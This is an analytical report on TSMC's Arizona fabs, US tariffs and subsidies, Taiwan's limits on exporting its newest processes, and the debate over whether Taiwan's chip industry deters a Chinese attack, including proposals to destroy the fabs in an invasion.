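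In February the US Supreme Court also struck down the original legal authority for the general tariff, and the administration has been rebuilding the tariff under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. Taiwan's traditional industrial and farm goods, a little over a fifth of its exports to the United States, currently pay 10%. On 25 November US trade officials proposed 15%, with public hearings from 25 January 2027. Chips and electronics make up more than 70% of the exports and come under Section 232 instead, so the ruling did not change their terms (台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026)). The cut in the general tariff from 20% to 15% therefore matters little to TSMC.

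Cheng said in November that the government would send both documents to the legislature only after the American process ends, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Scholars quoted in Taiwan's Liberty Times warned that if the legislature rejected them, the United States could respond with higher tariffs, since Section 301 sets no maximum rate.

### What TSMC has pledged

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab, a $12 billion project, in May 2020. It raised the total to $40 billion in 2022, when it added a second fab, and to $65 billion in 2024, when it added a third. In March 2025 it pledged another $100 billion, bringing the plan to $165 billion for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. It added a further $100 billion in July 2026, for a total of $265 billion. This is for four more fabs at 2 nanometres or beyond, making ten, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's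 *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026).

At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December 2026, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion. Trump, who attended, said this took the total to $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that Wei meant the $100 billion from July and that the total "remains US$265 billion", but the White House stood by $365 billion (Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026)). TSMC's figure is the right one to use because the company is investing the money and has announced no new plants to account for the larger sum.

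The US government and TSMC also give different reasons for the July pledge. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January agreement. In the same release, Wei attributes the pledge to strong demand from American customers over several years.

### What Arizona makes now

Only one of the ten planned fabs is producing chips. It uses N4, a 4-nanometre-class process now two generations behind TSMC's newest, N2. A16 and A14 come after N2.

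| Plant | Process | Stage in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | In production | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Building complete, equipment going in | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| Fifth fab | Newer than A16 | Groundbreaking on 4 December | No public date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No public date |

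Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC brought forward production at the second fab from 2028 because American customers wanted chips sooner. The structure was complete in 2025, but before production can begin, engineers have to stabilize the temperature, pressure and humidity, then install and tune the machines and get them working together. Customers must also test their own designs on the new line. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* forecasts only limited N3 volumes in 2027.

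The fourth fab is also at an early stage of construction. A14 is among the processes planned for Arizona, and AMD plans to use it there, but neither TSMC nor AMD has given a date. TSMC's 2028 target is for the A14 process in general, not for Arizona specifically, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) explains.

Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the first Arizona fab in 2026, and AMD has validated a server processor there. But the fab cannot make the logic dies for Nvidia's current Rubin accelerator, which need the N3P process. It could make dies for the previous generation, Blackwell, but they would have to go to Asia for assembly because there is no local CoWoS packaging. In an emergency, Arizona could therefore supply processors for phones and servers well before it could supply complete AI accelerators.

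### Cost, yield and staff

Estimates of what it costs to make chips in Arizona vary widely. Morris Chang, by then retired from TSMC, said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost 50% more than in Taiwan. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost her company between 5% and 20% more. Both figures can be right if TSMC absorbs part of the extra cost, which it can easily do with a gross margin above 66%. Su's estimate is more useful for judging whether customers will buy American-made chips.

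Tom's Hardware estimates that each Arizona fab costs around $55 billion to build. This looks like an error, because $55 billion is exactly a third of the $165 billion pledge, which was for six fabs and three other facilities. The earlier plan of $65 billion for three fabs works out to about $22 billion each.

TSMC says that its first Arizona fab has a yield comparable to that of its fabs in Taiwan, and no independent measurement contradicts it. However, the Arizona fab makes N4 chips, and TSMC had been running the 5-nanometre family, to which N4 belongs, in Taiwan since 2020. Matching Taiwan's yield will be harder for N3 and N2, because Arizona will have less time to benefit from Taiwan's experience.

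Staffing was harder. TSMC blamed a lack of skilled workers for delays at the first fab, which it had planned to open in 2024, and American employees disliked the long shifts usual in its Taiwanese fabs. It brought in experienced engineers from Taiwan to install equipment and train local staff. It also sent hundreds of newly hired Americans to Tainan, many for a year or more, whereas in 1976 ITRI had sent its engineers to RCA in the United States. TSMC now runs free training programmes for technicians in Arizona that do not require a college degree. It expects the first three fabs to employ 6,000 people, and Wei expects the whole site to employ 18,000 eventually.

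Taiwanese critics fear that the expansion will drain the island of engineers. Tom's Hardware cites 137,000 Taiwanese citizens working in the United States in November 2025 and links the recent increase mainly to TSMC. That total is poor evidence of a drain from TSMC, because the company's first three Arizona fabs will employ fewer than a twentieth as many people, including Americans. Losing a few hundred of its best process engineers would matter more, but a loss that small would not be noticeable in the total.

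### How much of TSMC's output could move?

Arizona currently has none of TSMC's leading-edge capacity if the leading edge means N3 and newer. If N4 is included, Arizona's share is below 11%. TSMC planned its first Arizona fab for 20,000 wafers a month, and its 3-nanometre process has a capacity of about 165,000. Arizona would have 11% of that combined capacity, but its share of the total is lower because TSMC also has large 5/4-nanometre and 2-nanometre lines in Taiwan.

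The plans are much bigger. TrendForce reports that Wei has said Arizona will have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond once the first six fabs are complete. North American companies bring in about 75% of TSMC's revenue. If they also take 75% of its most advanced wafers, Arizona could cover 40% of their orders (30/75), so the administration's 40% goal is plausible in size.

It is not plausible by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Construction of the six fabs will continue beyond 2030, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, also expects a slower shift, with Taiwan keeping 85% of advanced capacity in 2030 and 80% in 2036. If the other 20% in 2036 were all in Arizona, it would cover about 27% of North American orders. Kung's figures seem to include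 older advanced nodes as well as 2-nanometre chips, which may explain much of the difference from Wei's.

The four fabs added in July could raise Arizona's share only if TSMC builds more slowly in Taiwan, but it is speeding up there. TSMC is adding a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, due in the first half of 2027, ahead of Arizona's, according to TrendForce (2026). It has also doubled its worldwide pace of construction to nine fab phases a year, and its 2-nanometre lines in Taiwan are already ramping up (Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*).

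### Taiwan's limits on its newest processes

Taiwan's government has its own reasons to slow the move of advanced chipmaking to the US. In spring 2025 it was preparing tighter controls on exports of advanced processes and on chip investment abroad, according to Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). Officials first described an "N-1" principle, under which a Taiwanese company's overseas fabs must stay at least one generation behind its newest process at home. In November 2025 a science official described a stricter version, "N-2", requiring a two-generation gap.

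TSMC's timetable fits N-1 comfortably, but whether it fits N-2 depends on what counts as a generation. When Arizona starts N3 in 2027, Taiwan should be producing both N2 and A16. Arizona would then be two generations behind if A16 counts as a separate generation, but only one if it counts as a variant of N2. The same question will arise when Arizona starts N2 after Taiwan has moved on to A14. A strict reading of N-2 could delay Arizona by a year or two, but it would not stop the fabs from opening.

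Under either version of the rule, the United States cannot become independent of Taiwan by relying on TSMC. TSMC can make A14 chips in Arizona only after it has a newer process in Taiwan, so American customers who want the best process will have to keep ordering from Taiwan. The rule hardly affects the goal of a secure minimum supply, because N4 and N3 are good enough for that.

### Are the subsidies and tariffs worth it?

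Supporters of subsidies see them as insurance. Each chip buyer does best by ordering from the cheapest and most reliable fab, which is in Taiwan, and no single buyer will pay extra to protect the whole economy from an interruption. Critics reply that TSMC is enormously profitable and would have built in the US anyway. It pledged $200 billion of its $265 billion US investment after 2024, with no new grants. But its 2020 announcement came with an understanding that federal and state governments would support the project, and TSMC had to train a workforce and attract suppliers for the first fab. The grants were a reasonable price for that start, though similar grants for the tenth fab would be much harder to justify.

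Lutnick defends tariffs by arguing that foreign companies should pay to sell in the American market unless they manufacture there. Tariffs cost the Treasury nothing and put pressure on every supplier at once. Mihalick (2026), in *Broad Tariffs on Semiconductors Risk Economic Harm and American Security*, argues for narrower measures because broad ones would damage both the economy and national security. Chinese analysts quoted by Ma (2026), in *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*, predict higher costs and distorted investment, and doubt that tariffs alone can reshape such a global industry. Ma writes for the Chinese state-run Global Times, and China has an interest in the matter, but the point about costs still holds. American companies cannot yet buy enough leading-edge chips at home, so for several years a broad tariff would mostly tax them on chips they have to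 import.

The administration points to the tariff's exemptions, which protect the AI industry. But exempting data centres also means the tariff puts little pressure on the suppliers of AI chips. The pressure on them comes instead from the threat of a wider tariff later. That threat may have persuaded TSMC to expand in the United States, but the company had a strong reason to expand anyway because its 3-nanometre lines were fully booked, and some of that expansion was bound to go where its biggest customers are.

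Neither policy does much to make the US independent of Taiwan. TSMC's American fabs will rely on processes developed in Taiwan for as long as the company keeps its main research there, and its planned research centre in Phoenix is small by comparison. A fully independent supply would have to come from Intel. Samsung's plant in Texas could provide a less independent one, but both companies still need to win the big AI customers that TSMC already has.

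## Does Taiwan's chip industry protect it from attack?

TSMC's American fabs will depend on Taiwan for years. China claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force. Many Taiwanese believe that too many countries need their chips for China to risk an attack, and they call this protection the "silicon shield".

The term "silicon shield" comes from the journalist Craig Addison. His article *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000) was about computers as much as chips. Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of information-technology hardware, and Addison named Acer and Quanta alongside TSMC as suppliers to IBM, Dell and other American firms. His book followed in 2001, when the Taipei Times ran a similar article to announce it. Liu wrongly dates the idea to 2021. According to Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real*, President Tsai Ing-wen popularized the phrase that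 year with an article in Foreign Affairs.

The argument contains two separate claims, one about China and one about the United States. Each has four steps.

| Step | China holds back | The United States defends Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | China needs Taiwan's chips | The United States needs Taiwan's chips |
| Loss | A war would stop production | A war would stop production unless American forces prevented it |
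| Weighing | China's leaders think Taiwan is not worth that loss | American leaders think the loss would be worse than fighting China |
| Decision | China does not attack | The United States would fight, and China expects it to |

Addison's article is mainly about the American claim. It compares a future US intervention with the Gulf War, which Addison thought was more about Kuwait's oil than its freedom. The article covers very little of what China would lose.

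### Does China hold back because of the chips?

China needs Taiwan's chips. Domino Theory reports that Taiwan supplies about 36% of China's chip imports. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) cites a report that only 6% of the chips China used in 2020 came from its own factories.

American export controls have since reduced what China could lose in a war over Taiwan. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that this weakens the shield, because a country has little reason to protect a supply it cannot buy. However, Chinese factories still buy many of Taiwan's less advanced chips and assemble foreign brands' phones and computers, which use processors made by TSMC, so China would still lose a great deal.

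An invasion would almost certainly stop production, since the fabs need constant supplies of foreign parts and materials. With a blockade, Beijing might hope to keep the fabs intact and decide who gets the chips, but Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a tight blockade would soon shut them down too.

It is much less clear that China's leaders would give up Taiwan to avoid this loss. Chien-Huei Wu, a researcher at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, told Domino Theory that China would invade out of nationalism and that TSMC would play no part in the decision. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2023 that semiconductors would neither cause an invasion nor prevent one.

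McKinney and Harris reply that Chinese leaders do weigh Taiwan against other goals. The Communist Party has promised to modernize the country by 2035 and make it a great power by 2049, and an economic crisis would threaten both aims. They also cite Mao Zedong telling Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not want Taiwan back yet because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. Mao's remark is good evidence that Chinese leaders can wait, but his reason had nothing to do with trade.

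The long peace between China and Taiwan does not show that chips deterred an attack, because China had other reasons for restraint. McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, call that restraint "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to explain it. One was that China lacked the forces for a quick conquest. China also did not attack in the early 1980s, when the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC was making simple chips for watches and telephones. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that China now has a fragile economy and an army with little combat experience and a string of corruption scandals. The chips add to these reasons for caution, but they would probably change China's decision only if it were already close.

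### AI chips as a reason to attack

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also argue that Taiwan's chips could become a reason for war. America's lead in AI depends largely on TSMC chips that China cannot buy. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, they could slow American progress by cutting off the chip supply, and take Taiwan at the same time. This would work best before TSMC's foreign fabs can replace much of the lost production, so China would have a reason to act early. Xi Jinping has ordered China's armed forces to be ready for an invasion by 2027.

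Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not predict such an attack. They expect politics to matter more than AI in Beijing's decision, and they find it debatable whether Xi thinks human-level AI is near.

An attack also wouldn't close the gap quickly, because American companies would keep the accelerators they already have. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei would need about 26 years at its current rate to match what Nvidia will ship in 2026 alone. Huawei's output will grow and Nvidia's older chips will wear out, but catching up would still take years. Cutting off the supply therefore makes sense mainly to a leader who expects the next few years of AI development to decide the contest.

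### Would the United States fight for the chips?

The United States depends on Taiwan's chips much more than it did in 2000. Liu cites official estimates that Taiwan supplies over 90% of US imports of advanced logic chips, and a study that found TSMC chips in F-35 fighters and military communications.

But Addison's comparison with Kuwait is misleading. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, and crews had put the fires out by the end of the year. A fab that had lost its engineers and equipment would take much longer to recover, so the United States could win a war over Taiwan and still lose the chips. American dependence on Taiwan's chips gives Washington a strong reason to prevent a war, but a weaker reason to join one that has already begun. It could also lead Washington to press Taiwan for concessions to keep the peace.

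The United States also has reasons to defend Taiwan that are older than the island's chip industry. In the Taipei Times, the journalist Julien Oeuillet called the silicon shield a myth, arguing that Washington has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945 because of its location, and would still want to if the island were poor. His date is too early, because President Truman said in January 1950 that the United States would not give military aid to Chinese forces on Taiwan. Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to protect the island that June, after the Korean War began, but this was still decades before Taiwan had a chip industry. The Taiwan Relations Act, which calls any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force a matter of "grave concern", dates from 1979, the year before UMC's founding. The House Select Committee on China's *Ten More for Taiwan* still relies on the Act, and adds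 that a Chinese conquest would threaten allies such as Japan and the Philippines.

The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) attributes the focus on Taiwan "partly" to its chips but "mostly" to its position, which gives access to the Second Island Chain (a line of Pacific islands that includes Guam) and divides Northeast Asia from Southeast Asia. So Oeuillet is right that the American interest does not depend on chips, but chips may still add to it.

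It is hard to say how much they add. Domino Theory counts at least 41 arms sales to Taiwan notified to Congress after talks on an Arizona fab began in 2017, compared with 27 in the previous decade. Relations between the United States and China also worsened sharply in those years, which could explain the increase even if TSMC had no influence on it.

Opinion polls do not settle whether Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack, because people can think Taiwan's security matters and still oppose a war. In a 2026 Reagan Institute survey, nearly two-thirds of Americans said that Taiwan's security matters to US security and prosperity (Focus Taiwan, *Two-thirds of Americans say Taiwan's security matters to U.S*, 2026). Goldstein argues in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026) that protecting TSMC's fabs could never justify fighting a nuclear-armed China.

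War games are even less useful here because they begin after China has decided to attack. McKinney and Harris cite a report of one in which American forces did very badly. Such a result can suggest who would win a war, but not whether fear of losing chips would have stopped China from starting it. Official statements do address deterrence, but governments write them partly to influence their opponents, so they are weak evidence of what leaders would do in a crisis.

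### If all the leading-edge fabs were in Arizona

Nobody can observe how China and the United States would behave if Taiwan had no advanced chips, but we can work out which of their motives would remain. If every leading-edge fab were in Arizona, China would still claim Taiwan, and the Communist Party would still have staked its legitimacy on unification. Taiwan would still lie between Japan and the Philippines, so the United States would keep its main reason for defending it. But the United States would no longer have a chip supply to protect there, and China could no longer cut off American AI companies' chips by attacking Taiwan.

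If Taiwan's fabs moved to the United States, China would still risk losing chips in a war, because the United States could stop selling them. That threat would be more believable than it is now, since the United States could carry it out without losing its own supply. American leaders would also have less to fear from a war near Taiwan. The move would therefore remove one reason for the United States to defend Taiwan and one reason for it to stay out, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

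### The proposal to destroy the fabs

McKinney and Harris wanted to strengthen the shield by making sure that China would lose the chips if it invaded. They doubted that the United States could still defeat an invasion. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. They therefore proposed to deter China by ensuring that even a successful conquest would do it severe harm.

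Under their plan, Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded, perhaps with an automatic mechanism so that Beijing could not hope Taiwan would change its mind. The United States and its allies would offer refuge to TSMC's engineers and prepare a ban on chip exports to China. Taiwan could also aim missiles at Chinese fabs, including an SMIC fab in Shanghai.

They point to Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron mines during the Second World War. Germany never invaded. But it was buying Swedish ore throughout the war, which gave it a good reason to leave the mines alone, whereas China cannot buy TSMC's best AI chips.

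Carrying out the threat to destroy the fabs would be terrible for Taiwan. Asia Times puts the chip industry at 15% of the island's GDP, and a government losing a war would have to wreck it and leave its people to live with the result. An automatic trigger would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy the fabs.

In 2023, the Democratic congressman Seth Moulton spoke of telling China that "if you invade Taiwan, we're going to blow up TSMC". South China Morning Post's *Taiwan's hi-tech jewel is quietly fighting US industrial capture* treats this as an explicit warning from Washington, but Moulton alone could not set US policy. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that the armed forces would not tolerate TSMC's destruction. Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's intelligence chief, had told legislators in 2022 that nobody needed to destroy TSMC, because China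 could not run its fabs without foreign equipment such as ASML's.

Chen's point seriously weakens the proposal. If an invasion would stop the fabs anyway, destroying them would add little to China's losses and would mostly make it harder for everyone else to restart production. And if China had invaded to deprive American companies of AI chips, destroying the fabs would help it achieve that goal.

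The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects to demolishing TSMC's plants because Taiwan would need their chips to make missiles during the war, and recommends a chip embargo on China instead. The objection is fairly weak, because a chip takes months to make and a short war would be fought with existing stocks. An embargo is better than demolition, since it is reversible and does not require Taiwan to ruin its own economy. But the United States already withholds the most advanced chips from China in peacetime, so it can no longer threaten to cut them off. McKinney and Harris admit that none of their proposed punishments would be enough alone, and export controls have made the loss of chips a weaker punishment since they wrote.

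### Do overseas fabs make Taiwan less safe?

When TSMC pledged another $100 billion to Arizona in March 2025, politicians from Taiwan's main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), said the deal endangered the island. Former president Ma Ying-jeou accused President Lai Ching-te of "selling" TSMC to Trump and called it a "major national security crisis". Fu Kun-chi, the party's chief whip, asked what would become of Taiwan's security if TSMC turned into an American company (Michigan Public's *Taiwanese chip giant's investments in U.S. stir 'silicon shield' security worries*). After TSMC's July 2026 pledge, KMT legislator Lu Yu-ling also asked whether officials had reviewed the investment (SETN's *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮！龔明鑫掛「這1」保證*, 2026).

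Lai's government presents the expansion as a source of strength. In September Lai said the chip industry had built new ties abroad and made the supply chain more resilient (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's chips link global partners, strengthen supply chain* (2026)). The cabinet has also promised to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan, which suggests it shares some of the KMT's worry.

Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, takes a position between the two. Hsu (2022) warned that Taiwan would lose its shield if TSMC diversified too far. In 2025 he told NPR that there is no shield without American security commitments. He also said Taiwan should make advanced chips in the United States but keep the newest generation at home.

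In a February 2026 article in Ketagalan Media, Juan Fernando Herrera Ramos makes the fullest case for TSMC's overseas expansion. He argues that Taiwan's leverage comes from TSMC's expertise rather than the location of its factories. In his view, the Arizona fabs give American workers, investors and politicians a stake in TSMC but still depend on research and engineers from Taiwan, so a war would hurt the United States at home as well as cutting off its imports. The Stimson Center also expects joint work on AI to deepen the American interest in Taiwan's security, but it finds that Washington's pressure to move production has damaged Taiwanese trust.

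This argument works only while Arizona depends on Taiwan. Herrera Ramos accepts this, writing that the shield would fail if the newest technology left the island. So both camps agree that American dependence protects Taiwan, and disagree mainly about how much the new fabs will reduce that dependence. Herrera Ramos probably has the stronger argument for the next decade, since Taiwan's economics minister expects the island to keep 80% of advanced capacity in 2036. The KMT's concern could become much more serious after that.

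Both camps also assume that a country that depends on Taiwan will want to protect it. Chung reports in *Has Lutnick signalled the end of Taiwan's 'silicon shield' against Beijing?* that Lutnick instead called the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan a vulnerability for America, and that his answer was to move production. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) describes the same problem from Taiwan's side: the more indispensable its chips become, the harder other countries try to replace them. Reducing the dependence is slow and expensive, but far less dangerous than a war with China.

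The Taiwanese public is divided over TSMC's expansion, according to Domino Theory. Anadolu Ajansı reports that when a May 2026 poll asked 1,127 people how best to keep Taiwan safe, 44.9% chose stronger self-defence, 29.7% goodwill towards China and only 11.8% closer defence ties with the United States. The question did not mention chips, so the poll cannot show whether people think the chip industry protects Taiwan, but it suggests that few would rely mainly on American help.

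Oeuillet worries that the chip industry could weaken Taiwan's defence. High-tech workers have prospered while many other young people struggle to pay rent, and Oeuillet fears that such an unequal society will seem less worth defending. If so, the industry could make Taiwanese people less willing to fight for Taiwan, even if it makes the island more valuable to its allies.
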